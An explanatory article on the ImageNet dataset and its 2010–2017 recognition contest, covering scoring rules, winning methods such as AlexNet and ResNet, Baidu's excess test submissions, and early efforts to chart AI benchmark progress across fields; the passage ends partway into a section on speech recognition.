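# ImageNet scores and the trend plots that showed rapid gains across AI

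## What ImageNet measured and how a score becomes a point on a plot

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs that computer scientists built to train and test programs that recognise objects. Each photograph is labelled with the name of something in it. From 2010 to 2017 ImageNet's makers ran a yearly contest on part of the collection, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC), and the best error rate fell from 28.2% to about 2.3%. The contest served as a benchmark, meaning that researchers could compare systems on a fixed task with fixed data and a scoring rule. From about 2013 a few people, including the Bloomberg reporter Jack Clark, gathered scores from ImageNet and other benchmarks, plotted them by date, and saw that vision, speech and game playing were all improving at once. How well such a plot measures progress in AI depends on what each point represents.

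### The photographs and their labels

Fei-Fei Li's group, then at Princeton University, published ImageNet in 2009. The group took its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a hierarchy. "Husky", for example, sits under "working dog", which sits under "dog", and so on up to "mammal". WordNet has around 80,000 sets for nouns. In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) aimed to find 500 to 1,000 images for most of these sets, and at publication they had 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) later counted 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, the organisers' history of the contest. According to the ImageNet website, the group built the dataset because researchers wanted a common benchmark for naming objects and because learning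 programs needed far more examples than anyone had yet collected.

For each category, the group searched several image search engines for its WordNet synonyms, first in English and then in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Only about one result in ten showed the right object, so the group paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to vote on whether each image contained it. Subtle categories needed more votes, because two votes in favour and none against gave 97% confidence that a picture showed a cat, but only 83% that it showed a Burmese cat. When separate checkers reviewed a random sample of categories, they agreed with 99.7% of the labels.

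The workers were asked only to confirm that a photograph contained a particular object, such as a strawberry, not to say what else was in it or whether that object was the main thing there.

### Training, validation and test images

The contest used 1,000 of the categories, picked so that none contains another, so a program never had to choose between "dog" and "husky". PASCAL VOC, the contest that ILSVRC took as its model, had 20 categories. From 2012 on, the organisers supplied 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images.

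A program learns by adjusting itself until its answers match the labels on the training images. A good score on those images proves little, because the program could have memorised them. Its builders therefore test different versions on the validation images, which are labelled but not used for training, and keep the version that does best. This introduces a milder bias, because the best of many versions will have won partly by happening to suit those 50,000 images, so the test images are used only for the final score.

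A test set works like an opinion poll. The 100,000 photographs are a sample that stands in for all the photographs of the same kind that the program might be given. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list three conditions that together justify generalizing from the sample to the population: the test images have had no influence on the program, they are independent draws from one source, and there are enough of them.

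The organisers hid the test labels to keep the test images from influencing the programs. Russakovsky and colleagues describe three ways to run a contest. They thought that releasing the test images with their labels and trusting teams to score themselves left too much room for fitting programs to the test. Withholding the images as well and running each team's software themselves was impractical with a test set of this size. Instead, they released the images without the labels. Each team ran its program on the test images and uploaded a text file of guesses, which the organisers scored. After each contest, a server stayed open for further entries, with a limit of two per team per week. Without a limit, a team could submit a thousand small variations, keep whichever scored highest, and end up with a score that its program would not match on new photographs. The 2010 contest is the exception,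 because the organisers later published its test labels.

### Five guesses at one label

Two scores are common in the ImageNet literature. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the program's first guess matches the label. Top-5 error is the share for which none of the program's five guesses matches the label. Better programs therefore appear higher on a plot of top-1 accuracy but lower on a plot of top-5 error.

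Russakovsky and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a photograph that contains a strawberry and an apple but is labeled only "strawberry". Suppose a program returns these guesses, from most to least confident: apple, strawberry, fig, lemon, pomegranate. Top-1 scoring counts this as wrong, even though the picture contains an apple, while top-5 scoring counts it as right because "strawberry" is on the list. If the guesses were apple, fig, lemon, pomegranate and orange, the program would fail under both rules. The contest rules published in ImageNet (2012) give each guess a 0 if it matches the label and a 1 if it does not. Each image gets the lowest of its five values, and the error is the average over all test images. With 100,000 test images, one percentage point of error is 1,000 photographs. Five different random guesses per image would give an error of 99.5%, which is exactly what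 one entry scored in 2014.

The organisers allowed five guesses because they could not afford to label every object in more than a million photographs. Each image had only one label, so allowing a single guess would have marked programs wrong for correctly naming other objects in the photograph. In the first two contests, the organisers also tried top-1 error and a graded measure, which treated mistaking one dog breed for another as a smaller error than mistaking a dog for a container ship. All three measures ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers kept only top-5 error.

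The rule can give odd results for individual pictures. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the example of a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer". A program that guesses that breed, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan gets full marks, while one that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign gets none, even if the picture shows a dog sitting in a street. Five guesses also help when a photograph shows only one object. From 2012 the 1,000 classes included 120 dog breeds, and a program that could not tell five similar terriers apart could list all five.

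### Convolutional networks

Most of the programs behind the later scores were neural networks. A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers that give the amount of red, green and blue at each point. A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns this grid into a score for each class. The formula is arranged in layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's output, applies a simple non-linear step, and passes the results to the next layer. Training means running a labelled image through the network, measuring how far the answer is from the label, and shifting every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the mistake. This is repeated over the whole training set many times. In a convolutional network, each unit takes its input from a small patch of the layer before, and the same small set of weights, called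 a filter, applies to every patch across the image. Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutional Neural Networks* explains that this design suits pictures because nearby pixels tend to be related. It also needs fewer weights, since a filter that picks out an edge in one corner works equally well in the others. The early layers come to respond to edges and the later ones to whole objects. The network that won in 2012 still had 60 million weights.

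### Building a trend plot

A trend plot tracks one metric on one benchmark. Each score reported in a paper or contest entry becomes a point, with its date on the horizontal axis and the score on the vertical axis. A line connects the record scores, meaning those that beat every earlier score. Researchers call the record at a given date the state of the art.

The first two ImageNet contests make a small worked example, using the top-5 errors that Russakovsky and colleagues list for every team.

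| Year | Top-5 error of each team (%) | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2, 33.6, 44.6, 46.6, 54.4, 58.3, 60.7, 70.1, 74.2, 75.1, 78.7 | 28.2 |
| 2011 | 25.8, 31.0, 36.0, 50.5 | 25.8 |

That makes fifteen points. The record line passes through two of them, falling by 2.4 percentage points in a year. The other thirteen are still worth plotting. The median entry fell from 58.3% to 33.5%, a drop about ten times as large, though much of it probably reflects which teams entered. Seven fewer teams competed in 2011, and almost none of the teams that entered that year did badly. The record line is useful because it depends less on how many weak teams enter, but it shows only the best result to date, so it can never get worse.

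Plotting a score also requires choosing a date for it. In 2012, teams could submit until September 30, and the organisers released full results on October 13. That gap hardly matters on a plot that spans seven years. But Russakovsky and colleagues printed the 2010 scores in a 2014 paper, and dating the points by that paper would place them four years late.

### Three questions to ask of the plot

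The conclusions a reader can draw from such a plot depend on whether its points are comparable, whether the score measures the ability named in the title, and whether the past trend helps predict future scores.

The scores in the example above are not strictly comparable, because the test changed. Between 2010 and 2011 the organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 classes, dropping some, such as "New Zealand beach", that have no clear outline to draw a box around. In 2012 they replaced 90 classes with more dog breeds. Russakovsky and colleagues still treat all the years as comparable because the number of classes and images stayed about the same. That seems reasonable for the fall in the record error rate from 28.2% to 6.7% between 2010 and 2014. The argument is weaker for the 2.4-point fall between 2010 and 2011, when about a third of the classes changed. Comparisons between 2012 and 2014 are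 more reliable because the data stayed the same.

Points on the same plot can also differ in training data or test images, which the axis does not show. Orange Labs in Beijing had an error of 15.2% in 2014 with the supplied training images and 14.8% when it added outside ones. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* notes that researchers commonly use the validation images, whose labels are public, as a test set. The chance selection of test images has only a minor effect. Russakovsky and colleagues estimated this effect by drawing test images at random from the full set, with repeats allowed, and rescoring the programs thousands of times. Error rates near 8% had a 99.9% confidence interval of about 0.3 points either way. That is too wide to separate the teams that came third and fourth in 2014, at 8.06% and 8.11%, but much smaller than the changes from year to year.

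It is harder to establish whether the score measures the ability named on the plot. A plot titled "image recognition" shows how well programs sort web photographs into 1,000 English nouns, 12% of them dog breeds. Freiesleben and Zezulka divide the inference into three steps: from the test images to similar images, from there to other image benchmarks, and from those to image classification in general. Each step needs its own evidence. They find that the ranking of programs holds across these steps much better than the percentages do, and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* reaches the same conclusion. So "the 2014 programs recognise images better than the 2010 ones" is a safer reading of the plot than "the best 2014 program recognises 93% of what it is shown". The average score also hides wide variation between classes. Russakovsky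 and colleagues took the best result for each class from any entry between 2012 and 2014. That result was perfect on 121 classes but only 59% on the hardest. The hard classes included hooks, water bottles, velvet and restaurants.

The contest's early results show that extending a trend line can produce bad forecasts. Extending the line from 2010 and 2011 would have given a record-low error rate of 23.4% for 2012, but the actual figure was 16.4%. Extending the new, steeper slope of 9.4 points a year would then have given 7.0% for 2013 and an impossible error rate below zero for 2014.

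## The contest record from 2010 to 2017

The winning top-5 error fell every year from the first contest to the last. Park, Liu and colleagues presented the winning scores for all eight years at the final contest, in *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (2017). The table below adds decimal places from each year's results and covers only entries trained on the supplied images. The entry counts include all the contest's tasks, and many teams submitted several entries.

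| Year | Entries | Winning team | Top-5 error (%) | Main change in method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 35 | NEC-UIUC | 28.2 | Hand-designed features with a linear classifier |
| 2011 | 15 | XRCE | 25.8 | Compressed Fisher vectors |
| 2012 | 29 | SuperVision (AlexNet) | 16.4 | Large convolutional network |
| 2013 | 81 | Clarifai | 11.7 | Refined filters |
| 2014 | 123 | GoogLeNet | 6.7 | Inception modules, 22 layers |
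| 2015 | 157 | Microsoft Research (ResNet) | 3.57 | Residual connections |
| 2016 | 172 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99 | Combination of existing designs |
| 2017 | 115 | WMW (SENet) | 2.25 | Channel reweighting |

### Hand-designed features, 2010 and 2011

ImageNet (2010) described the first contest as a "taster competition" alongside that year's PASCAL VOC. The winners came from NEC Labs America, the University of Illinois and Rutgers. Their program used two hand-written procedures, SIFT and LBP, to turn each small patch of a photograph into a short list of numbers. SIFT records the directions in which brightness changes, and LBP compares each pixel with its neighbours. A coding step then merged the lists from all the patches into one long list for the whole photograph. Only the final stage, a linear classifier called a support vector machine, learned from the labels. For each class, it multiplied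 each number by a learned weight and added up the results, then ranked the classes by their totals.

Most of the skill lay in choosing and combining features. ImageNet's results page for 2010 lists several versions of the winning entry. The version with one kind of feature coding had an error of 34.6%, and using two kinds lowered it to 28.8%. Tuning the classifier for five guesses lowered it further, to 28.2%.

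Xerox Research Centre Europe (XRCE), the runner-up in 2010, won in 2011 with what ImageNet (2011) lists as compressed Fisher vectors. A Fisher vector is a list of numbers that records how the patches in a photograph differ from a statistical model of typical image patches. A University of Oxford team that used the same method in 2012 had 135,000 numbers per photograph, or about 700 gigabytes for the training set at four bytes per number. Compression made it practical to train on the whole set.

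By 2012 this approach was producing little further improvement. The three best teams still using it scored 26.2%, 27.0% and 27.1%. The University of Tokyo team, which came second overall, submitted four ways of combining its features, and the best was only 0.8 points ahead of the worst.

### AlexNet, 2012

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the 2012 contest as SuperVision. Their network, now known as AlexNet, took each pixel's raw red, green and blue values as input and learned every later stage from the labelled images. Its error rate was 16.4%, almost ten percentage points below the runner-up's. The team wrote in the results published by ImageNet (2012) that the network had 650,000 units in five convolutional layers and three fully connected layers, in which each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer.

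Convolutional networks were already decades old. The difficulty was training such a large one in a reasonable time without it memorising the training images, and the team combined several techniques to do this.

Two features of AlexNet made training faster. Older networks passed each unit's total input through an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends. Where the curve is flat, changing the weights hardly changes the output, so the network learns slowly. AlexNet used rectified linear units, which output the total if it is positive and zero otherwise, so the slope stays at one for any positive total. The team also wrote fast convolution code for graphics processors (GPUs), which perform many simple calculations at once. Training took about a week on two GPUs.

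Other techniques discouraged memorisation. The team applied dropout to the fully connected layers, switching off a random selection of units at each training step so that no unit could rely on particular others being present. Data augmentation produces altered copies of the training photographs. *Deep Image* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2015) describes the usual method of the time: shrinking each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels and cutting out random squares of 224 by 224. Such a square fits in more than a thousand positions, and mirroring doubles the number of possible copies. For AlexNet, the team also shifted the colours slightly.

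Accounts of the contest give AlexNet's error as either 16.4% or 15.3%, and both are official scores. The 16.4% entry averaged five networks trained on the supplied images. For the 15.3% entry, the team added two networks first trained on the much larger Fall 2011 release of ImageNet. Russakovsky and colleagues use 16.4% when they compare years, because every other winner in their series used only the supplied images. Many accounts compare 15.3% with the runner-up's 26.2%, which overstates AlexNet's lead by about one percentage point.

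The 2012 test also seems to have been somewhat harder than the 2011 test. XRCE and the French institute INRIA reported that better training had cut their validation error by about 2% compared with the previous year's approach, but their contest error was 27.1%, higher than XRCE's winning 25.8% in 2011. The University of Amsterdam reported an error about 8% lower than its previous system's, but its contest error fell by less than 5%, from 31.0% to 29.6%. The 90 new dog-breed classes are a likely reason, since breeds are easy to confuse. This evidence is weak because the teams may have changed other things too, but it suggests that the 9.4-point fall in the record slightly understates the real improvement.

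### Smaller filters and more layers, 2013 and 2014

Matthew Zeiler's company Clarifai won in 2013 with an average of several large convolutional networks. Zeiler and Rob Fergus of New York University had developed a way to display the image patterns that activate a given unit, and Clarifai used it to choose its designs. AlexNet's first-layer filters were 11 pixels wide and moved across the image four pixels at a time. The displays showed that these settings lost detail, so Zeiler and Fergus made the filters 7 pixels wide and moved them two pixels at a time.

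In 2014, Oxford's Visual Geometry Group (VGG) used 3-by-3 filters throughout its networks, which had up to 19 layers with weights. Two such layers in a row cover the same 5-by-5 area as one larger filter but need 18 weights instead of 25 for each pair of input and output channels. (A channel is the grid of outputs that one filter produces.) Three layers cover 7 by 7 with 27 weights instead of 49. A non-linear step follows every layer, so the deeper stack can also represent more complicated patterns. VGG came second with an error rate of 7.3%.

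Google's winning entry, GoogLeNet, had 22 layers and an error of 6.7%. It was built from inception modules, each of which applies filters of 1 by 1, 3 by 3 and 5 by 5 to the same input and joins their outputs, so the next layer receives both fine and coarse patterns. Large filters need many weights when the input has many channels, so the module first uses 1-by-1 filters to blend the channels into fewer. For example, producing 64 outputs from 256 input channels with 5-by-5 filters takes 25 × 256 × 64 = 409,600 weights. If the module first reduces the input to 32 channels, it needs 8,192 weights for the reduction and 51,200 for the filters, about a seventh as many in total. Russakovsky and colleagues credit these reductions with letting Google make the network both deeper and wider with little extra computation.

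Some of the gain evidently came from teams getting better at training and running networks of a given design. In 2014 a team called XYZ entered a single network of Zeiler and Fergus's design and had an error rate of 12.4%, compared with 13.5% for Zeiler and Fergus's own entry the year before. The results do not show which changes helped XYZ.

### Residual connections and channel weights, 2015 to 2017

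By 2015 it was clear that adding layers alone would not keep improving results. A team at Microsoft Research found that a plain network with 34 layers did worse than one with 18, even on its own training images. Memorisation cannot explain this, because it would have improved the training score. In principle, the deeper network could have matched the shallower one by copying its layers and having the extra ones pass their input through unchanged, but training did not find that solution.

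Partial remedies already existed. *Training Deeper Convolutional Networks with Deep Supervision* (2015) describes attaching an extra classifier partway through the network to give the early layers a more direct training signal. This made an eight-layer network about 1% more accurate. Batch normalisation, another remedy, rescales the values passing between layers to keep them in a steady range. Google used it to reach an error rate of 4.82% in early 2015, between contests.

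Microsoft's winning design, ResNet, changed what each block of layers has to learn. A plain block turns its input x into an output F(x). A residual block adds the input back:

y = F(x) + x

If a block should ideally pass its input x through unchanged, a plain block must learn weights that reproduce x exactly, while a residual block only has to shrink its weights until F(x) is zero. Extra layers therefore do little harm at the start, and training can use them to make small corrections.

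The addition also keeps the training signal from fading. Training works backwards from the output, and each block multiplies the signal by its own slope. If every slope in a plain network were 0.9, less than a millionth of the signal would remain after 150 blocks. The slope of a residual block is F′(x) + 1, so the signal passes through almost intact even when F′(x) is close to zero. This is probably not the main reason for ResNet's success, because the plain 34-layer network trained badly even though it used batch normalisation, which also keeps the signal from fading. The Microsoft team favoured the first explanation, that small corrections are easier to learn than a complete transformation.

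The winning entry averaged six networks of different depths, the largest of which had 152 layers. Its error of 3.57% was below the organisers' estimate of 5.1% for a trained person. *The History Began from AlexNet* (2018), a survey of deep learning, attributes the 3.57% figure to the 152-layer network alone.

The 2016 classification winner, Trimps-Soushen, was a team from a research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security. It combined existing Inception and residual networks and reached a top-5 error of 2.99%.

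In 2017 a team from the Chinese company Momenta and the University of Oxford won with SENet. A convolutional layer produces many channels, each recording where one pattern appears. SENet adds a small block that decides how much each channel should count for a given image. The block averages each channel over the whole image, uses two small layers to turn the averages into weights between 0 and 1, and multiplies each channel by its weight. If the image looks like an underwater scene, for example, the network can give more weight to channels that respond to fins and less to those that respond to wheels. *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017) reports a winning error of 2.251%, about 25% below the previous year's, and only a slight increase in computation from the blocks. SENet also built on earlier advances, and *Squeeze and Excitation Networks* (2018), the later conference version, lists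 batch normalisation and ResNet's connections among the work that made deeper networks trainable.

### How quickly other teams switched

After AlexNet, other teams soon switched to deep learning. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2020) counts no deep-learning entries in 2010 and 2011 and one in 2012, with nearly all entries using it by 2014. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the vast majority of entries already used deep convolutional networks in 2013, so most of the change took only a year.

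Scores improved across the field as the method spread. The median team's error fell from about 27% in 2012 to about 18% in 2013. Half of the 18 teams that entered classification in 2013 beat AlexNet's 16.4%, and all but one at least matched the 2012 runner-up.

Newcomers could explain part of that, since three times as many teams took part in classification. But the groups that stayed show the same pattern. Oxford's VGG had an error rate of 27.0% in 2012 with Fisher vectors, which it called "a conventional pipeline", then 15.2% in 2013 and 7.3% in 2014 with convolutional networks. The University of Amsterdam's error rate fell from 29.6% to 14.3% to 12.1% over the same years. It seems unlikely that either group could have halved its error in a year by refining its old features, since the best entries using such features had stayed near 26%.

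Dotan and Milli ask why this contest had so much influence. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's team had won four image competitions with deep learning between May 2011 and September 2012, with far less effect on the field. They think ImageNet's size was an important reason, and that the 2012 result persuaded researchers that larger datasets and more computing power would bring progress. They also argue that judging methods under those conditions favours deep learning, which needs plenty of both. This is a good objection to the claim that convolutional networks are better in general, since other methods can do better with little data. It does not change the contest result, which came from a task with 1.28 million training images.

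### Finding objects as well as naming them

The classification score counts a correct name however the program arrived at it. A program could learn that a photograph of open sea probably contains a ship without learning to find the ship. In 2011 the organisers added a localisation task to test whether programs could locate the objects they named. A program again gives five guesses, but it also draws a box around the object for each one. A guess counts only if the name is right and the overlap between the drawn box and the true one is more than half of the total area the two cover.

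The detection task, added in 2013, is harder. A program must find every instance of 200 object classes in scenes that may contain many objects. The score, mean average precision, rises when a program finds more of the objects and falls when it reports objects that are not there.

| Year | Classification error (%) | Localisation error (%) | Detection precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 25.8 | 42.5 | – |
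| 2012 | 16.4 | 34.2 | – |
| 2013 | 11.7 | 29.9 | 22.6 |
| 2014 | 6.7 | 25.3 | 43.9 |
| 2015 | 3.6 | 9.0 | 62 |
| 2016 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 66 |
| 2017 | 2.3 | 6.2 | 73 |

All three measures improved every year, but at different rates. Between 2011 and 2014, the classification error fell by a factor of 3.9 and the localisation error by only 1.7. Over the next three years, localisation error fell faster, by a factor of 4 compared with 3 for classification, and most of the localisation gain came in 2015. Someone who saw only the classification results in 2014 would have overestimated how well programs could locate the objects they named.

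Russakovsky and colleagues, who organised the contest, found signs that backgrounds helped entries name objects. They took the best result for each class from any entry between 2012 and 2014 and grouped the classes by the real-world size of the object, adjusting for how much of the picture it filled. Very large things, such as mosques, toyshops and steel arch bridges, were among the easiest to name, at 96.4% accuracy, but the hardest to locate, at 73.4%. Large things, such as lions and schooners, were easy both to name, at 97.0%, and to locate, at 82.4%. The organisers concluded that the largest objects tend to appear against distinctive backgrounds, which help in naming the object but not in drawing a box around it.

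In detection, the winning score nearly doubled from 2013 to 2014, partly because the organisers had enlarged the training set and the winner also used the classification images. Russakovsky and colleagues estimated the effect of this extra data. The University of Amsterdam's 2013 system improved from 22.6% to 26.3% when trained on the larger set, and adding the classification images gave other systems between 1 and 4 points. Amsterdam's new method for 2014 scored 32.0% when trained on the same larger set. The extra data therefore explains only a modest part of the 21-point rise. Researchers also gave up hand-designed features later in detection than in classification. The 2013 detection winner still used them to find objects and used a convolutional network only to adjust the scores.

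### What the rules held fixed

From 2012 every team could train on the same images and classes, and only the organisers had the test labels. Google reported that GoogLeNet had an error of 6.66% on the validation images, and its error on the hidden test images was 6.656%. The close match suggests that the safeguards worked and that Google's choices on the validation images had not noticeably inflated its score.

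The rules allowed teams to average the predictions of as many networks as they liked. Networks that start from different random weights make partly different mistakes, so averaging cancels some of them. The next table compares single networks with the averages that the same teams submitted. SuperVision's single-network score comes from *Training Deeper Convolutional Networks with Deep Supervision*, and GoogLeNet's comes from Wu and colleagues. Both are validation scores. The other figures come from ImageNet's 2014 results.

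| Team | Year | One network (%) | Several networks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperVision | 2012 | 18.2 | 16.4 |
| Microsoft Research | 2014 | 9.1 | 8.1 |
| VGG | 2014 | 8.4 | 7.3 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 7.9 | 6.7 |

Averaging the predictions of several networks cut the error by between 10% and 16%. This barely affects the trend, since from 2012 to 2014 the error fell by a factor of 2.3 for the best single network and 2.5 for the winning average. It has more effect on the order of the leading teams. After the 2014 contest, VGG reduced its single-network error to 7.1% on the validation images, compared with GoogLeNet's 7.9%, so a trend plot of single networks would show VGG with the record instead of GoogLeNet. Many entries also averaged predictions over several crops of each test photograph, which takes extra computation that is not reflected in the score.

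Outside data made little difference. In 2012, additional images and two more networks together lowered AlexNet's error by 1.1 points. Outside data lowered Clarifai's error by half a point in 2013. In 2014 the organisers created a separate track for entries that used outside data, and the winner's error was 11.4%, far higher than GoogLeNet's. In 2017 one team's error was 2.74% without outside data and 2.71% with it, while another team did slightly worse with it.

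Teams could also tune their programs on the labelled validation images. In 2014 Andrew Howard, an independent entrant, cut his error from 8.9% to 8.2% this way. He finished fourth, just behind Microsoft Research, which had also tuned on those images.

The rules did not limit computing power. SuperVision trained on two GPUs. The 2017 winners' slides, available from ImageNet, describe training on batches of 1,024 or 2,048 images with 32 images on each GPU, which implies 32 or 64 GPUs, of newer models than SuperVision's. The contest record shows how far the error fell, but not how much of the drop came from better ideas rather than more hardware.

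Teams also had years to adapt to the same test. The classification set had 1,431,167 images in 2017, the same number as in 2012, so the organisers had probably kept the same test photographs throughout. Although the labels were hidden, researchers could learn from each year's results which methods suited those photographs.

### Baidu's extra submissions

In early 2015, between contests, several companies used the test server to compete for the record. Microsoft reported 4.94% and Google 4.82%. Then a team led by Ren Wu at the Chinese search company Baidu reported 4.58%, which the team's paper, *Deep Image*, called "the best result to date". The paper described an average of six networks, heavy data augmentation, higher-resolution images and a purpose-built supercomputer with 144 GPUs.

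On May 19, 2015, the organisers announced that one group had created several accounts to avoid the limit of two test submissions a week. They did not name the group in that notice, but identified it as Baidu in a fuller statement on June 2. ImageNet (2015) reported that the team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between November 28, 2014 and May 13, 2015, including more than 40 in five days in March. The limit would have allowed about 48 over the whole period.

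The organisers said the team's results might not be comparable with anyone else's and asked it not to submit again for 12 months. Wu's team apologised and withdrew *Deep Image*, citing a mistake related to its submissions to the server. Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post* that Baidu had dismissed a team leader after an inquiry found that he had told junior engineers to exceed the limit. Wu, who lost his job, disputed this. "We didn't break any rules," he told AIwire (2015).

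The organisers warned that a team with additional submissions can keep the best of many nearly identical programs and use the test scores to decide what to work on next. With 100,000 test images and an error near 4.6%, chance alone gives a score a standard deviation of about 0.07 points. If chance affected 200 equally good programs independently, the best would beat the average by about 2.7 standard deviations, or 0.18 points, compared with Baidu's lead over Google of 0.24 points.

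That estimate is probably too high for simple selection, because similar programs tend to fail on the same photographs, so most of the luck in their scores is shared. The estimate does not limit the advantage a team can gain by letting test scores guide its research, and the published scores are not enough to measure that advantage. Baidu's system may have been the best at the time, but its 4.58% error rate cannot establish that. Any lead of a few tenths of a point calls for similar but milder caution, since even a team that follows the rules gets two tries a week.

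Baidu's case barely affects the longer trend. Without its point, a plot would show the record at 4.82% for the few months until ResNet, and a 0.2-point gain from luck cannot explain a 26-point fall in the error rate.

### The last contest

The contest ended in 2017. The top four teams that year had error rates of 2.25%, 2.48%, 2.74% and 2.96%, all lower than the 2016 winner's. SENet, which came first, beat the runner-up by 230 photographs out of 100,000.

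Wrong labels could have accounted for a noticeable share of SENet's remaining errors. Russakovsky and colleagues had checked 1,500 of the test images by hand and found five with a wrong label. At that rate, about 330 labels in the whole set would be wrong, compared with the 2,251 photographs that SENet missed, though five cases are too few for a precise estimate. After the yearly contest ended, new points on ImageNet plots came mainly from research papers, which usually report scores on the validation images.

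## Graphs of published scores across vision, speech, language and games

The ImageNet contest mostly tested object recognition in images. To see whether AI was improving more widely, people needed scores from other fields, and before 2017 there was no single place to look them up. A few people copied results from research papers and drew their own graphs.

### Clark's graphs

Jack Clark graphed published AI scores while he was a reporter at Bloomberg. On the company's *Odd Lots* podcast in June 2026, he recalled spending two years printing out AI papers at the office and plotting scores in computer vision and Atari video games. He saw "the beginning of an exponential" in vision, sound, video and game playing, according to The Transcript Desk's *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*. "It was everywhere," he said, and he concluded that AI was a general-purpose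 technology at the very start of its development.

Clark was describing graphs he had made about ten years earlier, and he has since co-founded Anthropic, an AI company with a stake in the curve continuing to rise. But some evidence from the time shows that he was already convinced of AI's importance. One of the hosts, Joe Weisenthal, read out a message of August 2, 2016 in which Clark explained that he was leaving journalism because AI was "more important than anything else".

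There is less evidence for the graphs. *Why 2015 Was a Breakthrough Year in Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, 2015), published by Bloomberg that December, included six charts. Its text gives only one benchmark result, an error rate of about 5% in image recognition. Much of the rest is about adoption, such as Google's growth from sporadic use of deep learning in 2012 to thousands of projects in 2015.

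Clark's personal website comes closer to the claim he made on the podcast. In 2015 he repeated a remark that speech recognition was where image recognition had been in 2011, and he predicted that speech would go through "the same evolution". In *Why AI development is going to get even faster*, he later described neural networks spreading to robotics and genetics. He also built a collection of AI progress measurements with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher. Eckersley and Nasser (2017), in *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, credit it as a source for their own, much larger collection.

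Clark was clearly tracking several fields by 2015 and expected them to follow similar paths. But the best way to check whether scores really rose "everywhere" is to look at collections of scores compiled by other people.

### Other collections

Katja Grace made one of the earliest collections of such scores for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. She wanted to know how quickly software improves, as a guide to what might happen once AI systems could improve themselves. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) covered logic solvers, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, optimisation problems such as scheduling, and machine learning.

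Grace worried that people tend to write about problems on which progress has been unusually fast, so she trusted contests more than surveys written afterwards. Her results for logic solvers, programs that search for true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions, support this. The solvers' performance improved by 5–15% a year in regular contests, but surveys that used problems chosen after the fact showed significantly faster progress. Most trend plots are surveys of this kind. Grace also suspected that easily measured abilities improve faster than others, partly because researchers try to improve the measured scores.

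Computer vision specialist Rodrigo Benenson kept tables of results in his field on a website called *Are we there yet?*, and speech recognition specialist Gabriel Synnaeve did the same for his field under the title *WER are we* (WER stands for word error rate).

In May 2016 Vladimir Shakirov of the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology put vision, speech and language scores into one paper, *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence*, to show that superhuman AI was possible within five to ten years. He mixed two kinds of entry when copying the ImageNet scores. For 2012 and 2013 he used entries trained with outside data, but for 2011 and 2014 he used entries limited to the supplied images. As a result, his table overstates the fall in the error rate from 2011 to 2012 by about a percentage point.

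Sarah Constantin published a survey called *Performance Trends in AI* in January 2017. She asked a more precise question than the others. For each field, she looked at whether scores had jumped above their earlier trend when researchers adopted deep learning or had simply continued along it. (She later withdrew her view that image recognition was slowing down, because it depended on her choice of scale.)

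The largest collection came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an online civil liberties nonprofit. Peter Eckersley and Yomna Nasser launched it in June 2017 as a web page that anyone could edit. EFF wanted to know the "ratio of hype to real progress" and which kinds of AI would soon raise legal and political problems. The project stopped at the end of that year. By then the first AI Index had appeared, a report that began at Stanford University and that Clark co-wrote. It covered scores in vision, speech and language, along with figures on research papers and investment.

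### How the EFF collection works

Eckersley and Nasser arranged their data in three levels. A problem is an ability, such as recognising speech. A metric is one way of measuring it, usually a benchmark. A measurement is the score of one program on one date. A saved copy from August 2017 has 57 problems, 129 metrics and 1,636 measurements.

Thirty-four of the 57 problems had no metric. They included learning from a single example, recognising when an answer is uncertain, and applying what was learned in one setting to another. Nobody could have plotted a trend for them, so any claim that scores were rising everywhere could apply only to the other 23.

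The editors asked contributors to enter results at or near the record, and to date each one by the first version of the paper that reported it. They admitted that they had not checked this carefully for their first hundred or so measurements. Many older results are dated July 1, which looks like a placeholder for papers where only the year was known.

Other slips are visible in the tables:

- For ImageNet in 2014, Eckersley and Nasser list VGG's 7.4% and leave out GoogLeNet's winning 6.7%. They also keep Baidu's 4.58%, under the name "withdrawn".
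- Two different question-answering programs from August 2017 have identical scores to three decimal places on two measures, which is probably a copying error.
- The Atari game *Pitfall!* appears twice under different spellings.
- The program that imported Benenson's tables skipped more than 30 results on finding objects in photographs.

None of this would reverse a trend lasting several years, but a difference of a point or less between neighbouring dots on such a graph may come from how someone entered the scores.

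### Speech

The main speech benchmark of the period was Switchboard, a set of recorded telephone conversations. Researchers score a transcript by its word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words spoken

If someone says "I might go there on Sunday" and the program writes "I might go on a Sunday", one word is missing and one is added. That makes two mistakes in six words, or 33%.

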